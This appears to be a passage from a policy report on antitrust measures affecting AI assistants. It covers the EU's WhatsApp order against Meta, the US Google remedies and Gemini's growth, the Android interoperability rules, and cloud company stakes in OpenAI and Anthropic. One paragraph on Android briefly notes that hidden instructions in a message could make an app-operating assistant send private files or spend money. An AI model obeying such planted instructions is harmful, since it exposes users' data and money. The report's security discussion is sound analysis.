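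The Commission chose its legal test based on that history of access. Under the Bronner judgment of 1998, a dominant company normally has to share its infrastructure only if rivals cannot do without it. In the Android Auto case of February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this condition does not apply to infrastructure a company has developed for others to use. Schrepel analysed 676 Commission decisions and found that only the WhatsApp decision cites Android Auto.

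The Commission's case for irreparable harm depends on timing. Ribera argued that AI assistants were at a critical stage, when small companies could still challenge large ones. If they lost access to WhatsApp's users, some might have to leave the market, or it might tip towards one company. A final decision could then punish Meta but not bring back the lost competitors. EU investigations of this kind take almost four years on average, according to Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures*. The late Media Player remedy shows why the Commission might not want to wait.

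The danger to small developers is more plausible than the danger of the whole market tipping to Meta AI. ChatGPT's popularity outside WhatsApp made tipping unlikely, but a start-up that had built its business inside WhatsApp could run out of money within months. The Commission also had to weigh the consequences of a wrong decision. A mistaken order would deprive Meta of some fees and computing capacity for up to three years, whereas failing to act could let competitors disappear permanently.

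### Meta's three arguments

The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises the three arguments the Commission rejected: that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that their traffic put technical pressure on the system, and that the fees had restored access.

Rivals can also reach people through their own apps, websites and app stores. The Commission says that "access does not need to be indispensable" for a company to break the law by withdrawing it, and that WhatsApp is a key way to reach European consumers. The second claim seems overstated for OpenAI, since most of its users were not on WhatsApp. A little-known developer gains more from being on WhatsApp, because people already open it every day and don't have to be persuaded to install another app.

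This argument could still succeed. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* predicts that the final decision will depend on whether access is indispensable or just attractive. If the EU courts apply the Bronner test after all, the existence of other routes becomes a strong defence.

Meta explained the ban in October 2025 by saying that general-purpose chatbots sent more messages than its systems could handle and needed a different kind of support, ARY News reported in *WhatsApp to ban general purpose chatbots from its platform*. Meta had designed the interface for customer service. Ribera said that Meta had given no convincing justification for its policy. Meta also weakened its argument by later agreeing to carry the traffic once developers had to pay for it. That suggests the problem was cost or competition more than capacity, though it isn't conclusive, since a high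 fee would also have reduced the traffic. But if capacity was the problem, Meta could have limited how many messages each developer sent.

Ribera said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. For a user who gets ten replies a day, a developer would owe Meta between €14.70 and €39.69 over 30 days, while a typical paid subscription to an assistant costs around €20 a month and many people pay nothing. A user who gets 20 replies a month would cost the developer only €0.98 to €2.65, but even that is a lot for a free service. Meta charged for each message, so developers of the most-used assistants paid the most, and a developer that split a long answer into three messages paid three times.

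The fee applied only to AI developers. At the time, an airline could reply to its passengers for free, although Meta charged businesses for other messages, such as promotions. Charging by the message already accounts for volume, so Meta would need to justify the difference by something other than the larger number of replies an assistant sends.

Meta still charges AI developers in Brazil, so the country could provide a test of whether AI assistants can compete while paying a fee. If several pay and keep their users, they can. If none do, the Commission's view that the fee amounts to a ban looks right. The comparison is useful only if Brazilian rates are similar to European ones.

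### Who should pay for access

Meta objects most strongly to having to give rivals free access. It called the EU's order "regulatory overreach" and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). *Why the EU's Push to Open WhatsApp to Third-Party AI Assistants Threatens* (ITIF, 2026) adds that Meta would be subsidising its rivals' entry into the market and would have less reason to invest. Meta committed $60 billion to $65 billion to AI infrastructure in 2025.

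The Commission answered that Meta "has already made the business and investment decision to grant access". Meta had built and opened the interface without a promise that it could later exclude competitors, so the order is unlikely to have discouraged that investment. The effect on future platforms is more worrying. A company that opens an interface may now be unable to close it again, while one that never opens its system keeps the protection of the Bronner test. Some companies may therefore keep rivals out from the start.

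Schrepel found no earlier Article 102 order in which the Commission had set a price of zero, and he notes that the Commission did not specify in this decision what fee would be lawful. For a temporary order, going back to the old terms has the advantage that nobody needs to calculate Meta's costs, but it is less convincing as a permanent rule. On 1 October 2026 Meta started charging all other businesses for service messages, so in most of Europe an airline now pays to answer a passenger while OpenAI could answer the same person for free. A fee based on what the messages cost Meta would address this difference and would probably be low enough for small developers.

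### Where rivals can operate now

Meta allows general-purpose assistants on WhatsApp only where the law requires it to. The table shows the position in mid-October 2026, according to Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026).

| Users in | Rival assistants | Charge for replies |
|---|---|---|
| The EEA, including Italy | Allowed | None since 13 May 2026 |
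| Brazil | Allowed | Yes, since 11 March 2026 |
| Türkiye | Allowed | None |
| All other countries, including the UK, the US and India | Not allowed | – |

Türkiye joined the list on 15 October. Its competition authority had opened an investigation in June and told Meta not to put competing assistants at a practical disadvantage, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye launches anti-trust probe into Meta*.

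Meta appealed against the EU order at the General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. An appeal does not suspend an order unless the court agrees, and Meta was still giving free access in October. The IMS Health case is an encouraging precedent for Meta. The court suspended the Commission's interim measures in that case within months because it seriously doubted the legal reasoning, and the Commission eventually withdrew them.

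The order lets rivals return, but it is unclear how many have. OpenAI and Microsoft have already sent their WhatsApp users to their own apps, where they control the product and can charge for it. Rebuilding a WhatsApp version would make sense only if it brought in new users, and a court could end the free access at any time. Small developers have more to gain, but they may find it harder to raise money for a business that depends on a temporary order. If few return, the order may have come too late, or most rivals may not have needed WhatsApp much. Determining which explanation is right would require knowing how many users each developer kept after January.

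### What the order means for quality and safety

The Commission's summary of its findings covers dominance, access and the risk to competition. It doesn't compare Meta AI with other assistants or conclude that Meta AI got worse. Ribera spoke of protecting innovation and mentioned Europe's roughly 6,700 AI start-ups, but it's hard to tell from that figure how many would use WhatsApp or what they would build. Meta's spending suggests the company was still trying hard to improve its AI.

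The ban could nevertheless have weakened the pressure on Meta AI. While ChatGPT and Perplexity were in WhatsApp, a user could send the same question to two assistants and compare the answers within a minute. In the earlier investment example, that raises the share of users who compare products. The effect was probably modest, because many people did not know the rivals were there and ChatGPT's WhatsApp version was worse than its app. The ban may have mattered more in countries where WhatsApp is free to use but other data is expensive, because users there often had no other assistant available.

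Safety plays almost no part in the dispute. Meta defended the ban mainly on technical and commercial grounds, and the terms that the Commission restored had no special limits on general-purpose assistants. Developers therefore don't have to show that their assistants protect personal data or refuse dangerous requests, except where Meta's ordinary rules for businesses or the law require it. More choice could expose some users to a worse assistant than Meta AI. But the ban excluded developers regardless of how careful they were, and left users with an assistant that has drawn serious criticism for its conduct with minors.

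## Gemini on Android, in Google's products and on iPhones

Google has more ways than Meta to put an assistant in front of people, including most of those it uses for its search engine. Its assistant, Gemini, grew from 90 million monthly users in October 2024 to more than a billion two years later.

### How Gemini reaches people

Google's arrangements for Gemini differ in who pays whom and in what a user or buyer can refuse.

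| Route | Kind of arrangement | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Phones from Samsung and other makers | Preinstallation and default, which Google pays for | Choose another assistant or disable the app |
| AI answers in Google Search | Technical integration, arguably a tie | Use the "Web" filter, one search at a time, or another search engine |
| Workspace, Google's office suite | Tie | An administrator can switch Gemini off, which saves nothing |
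| Apple's Siri | Supply contract, in which Apple is the customer | Don't use Siri's AI features |
| Gemini app on iPhones | Ordinary download | Don't install it |

A Google executive testified in April 2025 that the company had begun paying Samsung that January to preinstall Gemini. The contract ran for at least two years and paid Samsung a fixed monthly sum per device, plus a share of any advertising revenue from the app. *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025), the remedies ruling in the search case, also lists agreements with Motorola and Lenovo. Competitors had deals on worse terms. Motorola agreed to preinstall the assistant Perplexity, but not on the home screen, and users could not wake it by voice.

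Google originally sold Gemini as an add-on to Workspace. In January 2025 it included Gemini in its business plans and raised the price of one popular plan from $12 to $14 per user per month. The same plan with the add-on had cost $32, so customers who wanted Gemini saved more than half, while those who didn't paid $2 extra. This is a stricter tie than Microsoft's, because companies can still buy Microsoft 365 without the full version of Copilot. But it is probably less dangerous to competitors, because Google has a much smaller share of the office software market.

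Google Search now puts AI Overviews, short answers from a Gemini model, above many of its links. Users can continue the conversation in AI Mode, which had more than a billion monthly users by July 2026, according to Pichai (2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). This counts as a tie only if AI answers and search results are separate products. ChatGPT's many users show that people want AI answers without a search engine. But search engines gave some direct answers long before they used generative AI, so Google could argue that it has only improved an existing feature.

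AI Overviews may also protect Google's position in search. Mehta found that they had increased American searches by 1.5 to 2 percent. In October 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was driving the fastest growth in searches in five years (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). More searches don't necessarily mean better answers, because people search again when the first answer was wrong as well as when they are curious.

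### Why a search case came to cover AI

No witness at the first trial in the search case, in 2023, described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search, but the first witness at the remedies hearing in April 2025 did. Mehta wrote that generative AI "changed the course of this case". He now wanted to keep Google from extending its dominance in search to AI, as well as to revive competition between search engines.

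His reasoning starts with the fact that tens of millions of people were already asking chatbots for information they would once have searched for, and developers were adding more search features. Under American law, a remedy for monopolisation should also leave in place no practices likely to create a monopoly in future. If the judge had restricted only the contracts for Google Search, Google could have signed similar ones for Gemini.

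Like Internet Explorer in 1995, Gemini was not itself dominant. OpenAI calculated that in December 2024 ChatGPT had about 85 percent of the American market and Gemini had 7 percent.

The strength of Google's AI rivals also persuaded Mehta to be more lenient. He found the AI market highly competitive, with many new companies and plenty of capital. He refused to make Google sell Chrome, saying Google had not used it to impose any illegal restraint. He also refused to ban Google from paying for defaults. A ban could have crippled some of the companies that receive the money, and well-funded AI developers gave him some hope that competition would return without one. He said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not return, according to Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*.

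### What the judgment forbids and allows

The detailed rules are in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which Mehta signed on 5 December 2025. They took effect 60 days later and last six years. For devices sold in the United States, Google may not:

- make a licence for its app store, or any other Google app, depend on whether a phone maker installs or promotes Gemini;
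- pay phone makers or mobile networks to keep competing assistants off their devices, or withhold licences from those that offer them;
- make payment for placing one product, such as Search, depend on the placement of another, such as Gemini;
- pay for the placement of Gemini under an agreement that lasts more than a year.

The rule separating payments can greatly reduce how much a competitor must offer a phone maker. Suppose Google would pay $10 a phone for placing Search and $2 for placing Gemini. If Google paid only when the phone maker placed both, a rival that wanted Gemini's place would have to offer more than $12. Under the judgment, the phone maker keeps the $10 whatever it does with Gemini, so the rival needs to offer only slightly more than $2.

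Apple gets similar freedom. If Google pays to be the default in one Apple feature, such as Safari, it can't make that payment depend on becoming the default in Siri or on another device. Apple can also promote other companies' assistants.

Google can still pay to make Gemini the default, and can outbid its competitors every year. It can put Gemini in its own phones and in Search, since Mehta refused to ban Google from favouring its own products. It can also supply Search and Gemini in a single software package, as long as the phone maker can disable whichever it doesn't want. Mehta rejected choice screens too, because he saw no evidence that they had improved competition between search engines.

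In a brief in September, Google called the enforcers' proposals on AI "vastly overbroad" (Google (2025)). The definition Mehta adopted in the judgment covers products that use generative AI and have answering questions on a wide range of topics as one of their main functions. A tool that only writes software would probably fall outside it. The models that Google supplies for Siri would probably fall outside it too, because Apple, not Google, offers Siri to users.

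Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors, which may use it in AI assistants. The data includes part of Google's index of the web and information about how users respond to results. These competitors can also buy search results from Google for up to 40 percent of their American searches in the first year, and for a declining share after that. To qualify, an AI developer has to plan to compete in search or search advertising and pass data security checks. A start-up that only wants its assistant to find better web pages may not meet the first condition.

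Opinions on the remedies differ mainly over the payments. Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, thinks Mehta fitted the remedy well to the offence, apart from the scope of the ban on Google's illegal conduct. Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* counters that the ruling barely addresses the central issue in the case, because Google can keep buying defaults. For AI, the objection is strong in one respect, because Google can pay for Gemini's placement out of search profits, which a start-up lacks. But OpenAI and other large developers can raise enough money to bid, and the yearly limit gives them regular opportunities.

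Phone makers show some sign of using their freedom. In February 2026 Samsung announced that its Galaxy S26 phones would come with both Gemini and Perplexity, which users could wake by saying "Hey Plex". Samsung might have done this without the remedies ruling, since it had been in talks with Perplexity before the ruling.

Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states that joined the case argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the court to overturn the whole verdict, arguing that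 it won its users by "competition on the merits", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If Google wins on liability, the rules for Gemini end too, because their only legal basis is the finding about search.

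### Access to Android in Europe

An assistant can be available on a phone and still be able to do much less than Gemini. The European Commission addressed this problem on 16 July 2026 with two binding decisions under the Digital Markets Act, which it summarises in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). About 60 percent of mobile users in the EU have an Android device.

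The first decision covers 11 Android features, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Some let a user start an assistant by voice while the screen is off. Others let the assistant read what is on the screen or carry out a task in another app, such as ordering groceries from a shopping list. Google has kept many of these features almost entirely for Gemini. It must now open them to other assistants free of charge, even those that are not the phone's default, and give competitors new functions as soon as its own services get them. Microsoft's competitors want a similar rule for Copilot.

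Google has until August 2027 to make most of the changes, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Phone makers may still preinstall an assistant, set it as the default and charge for doing so. The American and European measures therefore address different obstacles. In the United States, Samsung can promote a competing assistant without losing Google's payments for Search, but Google doesn't have to give that assistant Gemini's abilities. In Europe, a competing assistant will be able to do what Gemini does, but many users will still have to find and install it themselves.

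Google warns that opening Android so deeply would endanger users, because outside apps would bypass protections built into the device (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). The danger is real. Hidden instructions in a message could make an assistant that operates other apps send private files or spend money. But Gemini faces the same kind of attack, so the danger comes from what an assistant can do, not only from who supplies it.

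The Commission made a partial concession to Google. For five features, including control of other apps and access to their stored data, Google can require competing assistants to obtain a certificate showing that they meet privacy and security standards. Google must publish the final conditions by May 2027 and process each certificate application within four weeks. By contrast, the Commission's WhatsApp order included no special safety conditions for the assistants it let back in.

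Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises the compromise because the five features are the ones a competitor most needs, and Google will run the certification or approve the organisations that do. Some conditions, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", are vague, and a regulator can't easily check whether Google applies them fairly. Google can also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious, immediate harm to users. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission insisted that a gatekeeper must not choose who benefits from interoperability.

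The criticism is persuasive as an argument against letting Google decide which assistants pass, but less persuasive as an argument against certification itself. A certificate would give users information about safety that competition alone would not. The scheme would be more credible if an independent body set the tests and Gemini had to pass them too. Google would then have little to gain from unreasonably strict tests, and users would learn something about the safety of the assistant already on their phones.

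The second decision requires Google to share anonymised search data from January 2027, and AI chatbots that offer search are eligible to receive it. Google has appealed against both decisions to the EU's General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's complaint that the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android" and expose people's search histories.

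### AI answers under the UK rules

In October 2025, the UK's CMA gave Google strategic market status in general search. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, though the CMA said it would keep that exclusion under review. The CMA can therefore set rules for an AI answer at the top of a search page but not, under this designation, for the same answer in the Gemini app. It also designated Google's mobile platform that month, which could give it another way to regulate Gemini on Android phones.

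The most important proposal for AI, which the CMA made in January 2026, would let publishers keep their content out of Google's AI answers while staying in its search results. Google uses the same software to collect web pages for its search results and for AI Overviews. A newspaper can block OpenAI's software without losing much, but if it blocks Google's it disappears from Google Search. Mehta had rejected a similar idea in the United States because it had no connection with Google's illegal contracts, a connection the CMA's rules do not require.

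If Google can use material that publishers would refuse to any other developer, its answers may be better because of that access rather than its engineers' skill. Letting publishers opt out would make competition fairer but could make the answers worse, at least until Google paid for the material it lost.

### Apple's deals with OpenAI and Google

Apple controls what comes with an iPhone but has relied on other companies for its most capable AI. In December 2024 it connected Siri to ChatGPT. When Siri could not answer a question well, it could offer to send the question to ChatGPT, with the user's permission. OpenAI had no phone or operating system of its own, so in this case Apple's distribution advantage helped an independent developer.

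Elon Musk's companies X and xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025. They alleged that the two companies' deal made ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone, and deprived Grok of users and of the questions that help developers improve their products. They also accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT in its App Store. Apple replied that the agreement was not exclusive and that it planned to work with other developers. The judge refused to dismiss the case that autumn but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

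The lawsuit's account of Apple's motive resembles Carlton and Waldman's model. The lawsuit alleges that Apple feared assistants that could do everything a phone's apps do, because people would then care less about which phone they bought. But partnering with ChatGPT would be an odd response to that fear, because ChatGPT was already the most popular assistant and so the most likely to become such a product.

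It is also hard to see how competitors were shut out. iPhone owners could download Grok as before, and ChatGPT had won most of its users without Siri. An exclusive deal could still harm a small competitor, even if the company that benefits owns no platform. As with the Google search contracts, the harm depends on how many users the deal covers and how easily competitors can reach them another way.

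Apple's newer arrangement with Google works differently. In January 2026, the two companies announced that Apple would base the next generation of its own AI models on Gemini. On the *Q4 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also described Google as Apple's "preferred Cloud provider". Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year. The models are for Apple's own features, including Siri, so people who use those features don't become Gemini app users.

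Google pays Samsung to put Gemini on its devices, whereas Apple pays Google for Gemini's technology. Apple said it chose the technology after an evaluation because it was the most capable. That is fairly good evidence of quality, since Apple could have bought models from OpenAI or Anthropic and had its own reputation to protect. The evidence is imperfect because Google also pays Apple about twenty times as much each year for search as Apple pays for Gemini. Even if the two agreements are formally separate, each company has reason to keep the other satisfied.

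### What explains Gemini's growth

Gemini's user numbers give some idea of how much of its growth came from distribution and how much from quality. The figures below are for the Gemini app and exclude AI answers in Search. The early figures come from *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (Li, 2025), and the latest from *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). The monthly gains are approximate.

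| Date | Monthly users | Average gain per month | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 90 million | – | Gemini was the default on Google's newest Pixel phones |
| March 2025 | 350 million | 52 million | Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones came with Gemini as the default |
| September 2025 | over 650 million | 50 million | Better models and a popular image editor, Nano Banana |
| December 2025 | over 750 million | 33 million | Gemini 3 |
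| June 2026 | 950 million | 33 million | More Gemini features in Chrome, and a new video model |
| September 2026 | over 1 billion | 17 million | Cheaper, faster models |

The app grew quickly when Samsung began to distribute it, before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its first model to lead many rankings. Early users also made few queries. Google estimated that in March 2025 Gemini handled about 140 million queries a day, or 0.4 per monthly user, while ChatGPT handled 1.2 billion, or two for each of its 600 million monthly users. Growth and usage would look like this if many people found Gemini through a button on a new phone, tried it and seldom came back.

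Distribution explains the later figures less well. Google credited Nano Banana with 23 million new users within a few weeks of its release in August 2025, and Gemini became the most downloaded app in Apple's American App Store, where Google had no default placement. In the year to July 2026, daily users tripled while monthly users roughly doubled, so a larger share of users came back each day. Rijo also cites estimates by the research firm Comscore that Gemini's share of American prompts rose from 17 to 30 percent between January and June 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from 70 to 50 percent. Comscore published no margin of error, but changes that large are unlikely to be noise.

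However, the Gemini app kept growing without the best model. In July 2026, Pichai acknowledged that Google needed a more capable base model to catch up with its leading competitors, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger*. The app had gained about 200 million users in the previous six months. Default placement may have helped, but many people may also have been satisfied with a fast, free assistant that was slightly behind the best.

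Copilot's low use, despite being built into Windows, suggests that distribution alone would not have been enough for Gemini. The most likely explanation is that distribution brought Gemini most of its first few hundred million users, and more of them then stayed because the models improved. Comparing how often people use Gemini on iPhones and on similar Android phones would separate the two effects more clearly than worldwide totals do.

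Google shows little sign that its defaults have made it complacent about AI. It planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it for AI, and released a new generation of models, Gemini 4, that October. Pressure from a competitor without a platform seems to have mattered a lot. Google's researchers published the design behind most modern language models in 2017, but the company did not open a chatbot to the public until March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared.

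Some of that delay was due to caution. Google's executives told employees in December 2022 that wrong answers could damage its reputation more than a start-up's. In the earlier investment example, a large *L* had held the company back. ChatGPT's success gave Google more to lose by waiting, and it then released AI products faster, including AI Overviews, which made some widely mocked errors soon after their launch in 2024. Competition improved what Google offered, but it probably also lowered the standard a product had to meet before release.

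On 9 October 2026 Google limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, its lightest model, and it offers Gemini 4 Argon in the app only to paying subscribers. Google gave no reason, though it had said in July that demand for its AI exceeded supply. If many free users leave for ChatGPT or Claude over the next few months, that would suggest they choose on quality. If hardly any do, Google may be as free to lower Gemini's quality as its 2020 study found it was with search.

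## Partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies

When a customer leaves Gemini for Claude, Google still gets some of the money because it owns part of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and rents computing power to it. Amazon has a similar arrangement with Anthropic, and Microsoft has one with OpenAI. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the cloud companies that own shares in Anthropic also resell its models and sell competing AI.

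### How a partnership can work like a bundle

A developer of large AI models needs money, computing power and customers. A cloud company, which rents out the computers in its data centres, can supply all three. In return, the cloud company may get shares in the developer, part of the developer's revenue, the developer's promise to buy computing from it, or the right to build the models into its own products, as Microsoft did with Copilot.

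When a cloud company invests in an AI developer, the investment can act as the tying product and computing power as the tied product. Suppose a developer needs $10 billion of capital and plans to spend $8 billion on computing. A specialist company could supply the same computing for $7 billion but has no money to invest. If the cloud company will invest only if it also gets the computing contract, the developer will accept unless it can find another investor whose terms are less than $1 billion worse. When the developer accepts, the specialist loses the contract even though it would charge less.

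A Chicago School economist would reply that the cloud company gains nothing from the condition, because it could instead let the developer buy the cheaper computing and ask for $1 billion more in shares. The condition makes more sense if the cloud company wants to keep the specialist small or have a guaranteed customer before it builds a data centre.

Owning shares in a competitor also weakens a company's reason to compete with it. Suppose a business customer is worth $100 a year in profit to whichever developer serves it. Google owns 13.7 percent of Anthropic, so it gets back almost $14 when that customer moves from Gemini to Claude, plus some profit from supplying the computing. It gets nothing back if the customer moves to a developer in which it has no stake. The effect on Google's willingness to improve Gemini is probably small, but it grows with the size of the stake.

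### The terms at the end of 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Microsoft received about 27 percent of it, though later investors have probably diluted that stake. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing contracts first.

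Until April 2026, Microsoft had the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through a cloud. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that the end of this right opened the way for deals with Amazon and others. Under the new terms (Microsoft, 2026), OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company, but they will appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

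index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity* puts that share at 20 percent. It also quotes a memo in which OpenAI's head of revenue complained that the Microsoft partnership limited the company's reach among business customers. Amazon had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and the new terms removed the risk that Microsoft would sue over that deal, according to index.vn's *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50 billion Amazon deal*. The announcement doesn't define "first", which could mean months of exclusivity on Azure or just a place among the launch partners.

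OpenAI got out of its exclusive contract by bargaining, without a regulator's order. Few developers could do the same, because few have hundreds of millions of users and another cloud company offering them $50 billion.

Anthropic's terms became clearer when it listed on the stock market in November 2026.

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's stake | About 27% in October 2025 | 14.7%, without votes | 13.7%, without votes |
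| Developer's spending commitment | $250 billion | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Further money on offer | None announced | Up to $15 billion | Up to $10 billion |
| Who else can sell the models | Any cloud company, but Azure first | Google and Microsoft | Amazon and Microsoft |

Amazon is projected to hold 14.7 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon could raise its share to 23.8 percent by converting the rest of its loans. Neither investor can use its shares to outvote Anthropic's management. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that an independent trust can choose most of the directors and that a company owned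 by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

The cloud companies' influence is more likely to come from contracts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) calculates that Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 2026 and will receive at least six times as much from Anthropic's payments for computing over ten years. Anthropic must pay minimum amounts to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, these minimums make up about 31 percent of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments, and it cannot easily reduce them if its business slows.

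Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft to reach customers, and its filing describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Cloud marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The published contracts don't fully show how much power this gives the three companies, because Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets attached to Google's money and the capacity targets attached to Amazon's, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

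### What the FTC found in the contracts

The FTC began studying the three partnerships in January 2024, when Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. It sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, and collected answers and internal documents until September. Its staff published the results in January 2025 as *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which omits many names and figures, so readers often learn only that "at least one" company did something.

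All three partnerships gave the cloud company shares or rights to profits, and required the developer to spend much of the investment on that company's cloud. The staff call this "circular spending". One cloud company listed the spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another saw little risk in the arrangement, because it could use the equipment itself or rent it out if the developer ran out of money.

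In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud, or offer substantially better models on its own service than on that cloud. The developer and its partner both sell the same models, and this term stops the developer from winning customers with a better version.

The documents also show that executives at one cloud company agreed it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. This is direct evidence that a partnership can replace a competitor. But one company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was good enough, and all three cloud companies were developing their own models by the time of the report.

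The FTC staff named three risks. First, a cloud company might favour its partner when chips are scarce. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Second, a developer might find it too slow or expensive to move to another cloud. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest the company was still moving its software to Azure 17 months after its first deal with Microsoft. Third, cloud companies see confidential information that could help them compete with their partners. One could follow its partner's weekly revenue, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

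The study is strong evidence of what the contracts contained and why the companies signed them, but it can't show how the contracts affected competition. The staff questioned only the five companies involved, not their competitors or customers, and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), joined by another commissioner, disagreed with part of the report, and Ferguson became the agency's chairman three days later. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman, still described the report's significance as uncertain that August.

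### Why the UK did not block any of the deals

The CMA looked at five partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers under merger law. It can review a deal if the companies are big enough in the UK and one gains at least "material influence" over the other's policy, which can happen with much less than half of the shares.

| Deal | Decision | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
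| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No power to review | A small investment gave Microsoft no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Reviewed and cleared | Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | No power to review | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No power to review | Google had no material influence |
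| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | No power to review | Microsoft had influence from 2019, but this had not grown into control |

Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including its chief executive, and licensed its technology, but did not buy the company. In its Inflection decision, the CMA still treated the team and its know-how as a business, so companies can't avoid merger review in the UK just by hiring a company's staff instead of buying it.

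The decisions on Anthropic and OpenAI reveal a more serious gap. Merger law applies when influence over a developer changes, which in a young industry tends to happen before the developer is large. When Amazon invested in Anthropic, the threshold for review was £70 million of UK sales or a combined 25 percent share of a UK market. Anthropic's worldwide revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, and 1 percent of that would exceed even the £100 million sales threshold that Parliament has since set.

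The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, after Microsoft had helped Sam Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive when the board dismissed him. Fifteen months later, it decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. By then OpenAI relied less on Microsoft for computing power, which counted against a finding of control. The CMA warned that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. It had decided that merger law did not apply, so it never assessed whether the partnership harmed competition.

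Regulators can also act under laws that don't require a change of control. If the CMA designates Microsoft as proposed, it could set rules for some products that contain OpenAI's models. The FTC is already investigating how Microsoft bundles AI.

A group of ChatGPT subscribers made a more direct claim about quality when they sued Microsoft in San Francisco in October 2025. They alleged that Microsoft's exclusive contract with OpenAI had kept OpenAI short of computing power, which raised ChatGPT's price and lowered its quality. Press reports from 2024 offer some support, since OpenAI's leaders were complaining that Microsoft was too slow to supply servers. But chips were scarce everywhere, so OpenAI might have had to wait with any supplier.

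### Money, customers and the cost of delay

Partnerships have helped create competitors for the cloud companies' own assistants. Without Google's and Amazon's money, Anthropic would have found it much harder to pay for the computing that Claude needs. Unlike a default, a cloud marketplace lets a business use one service to test models from several developers on the same task. In the earlier investment example, this raises *a*, the share of users who compare products. If some of those businesses also test for security, it raises *o* too.

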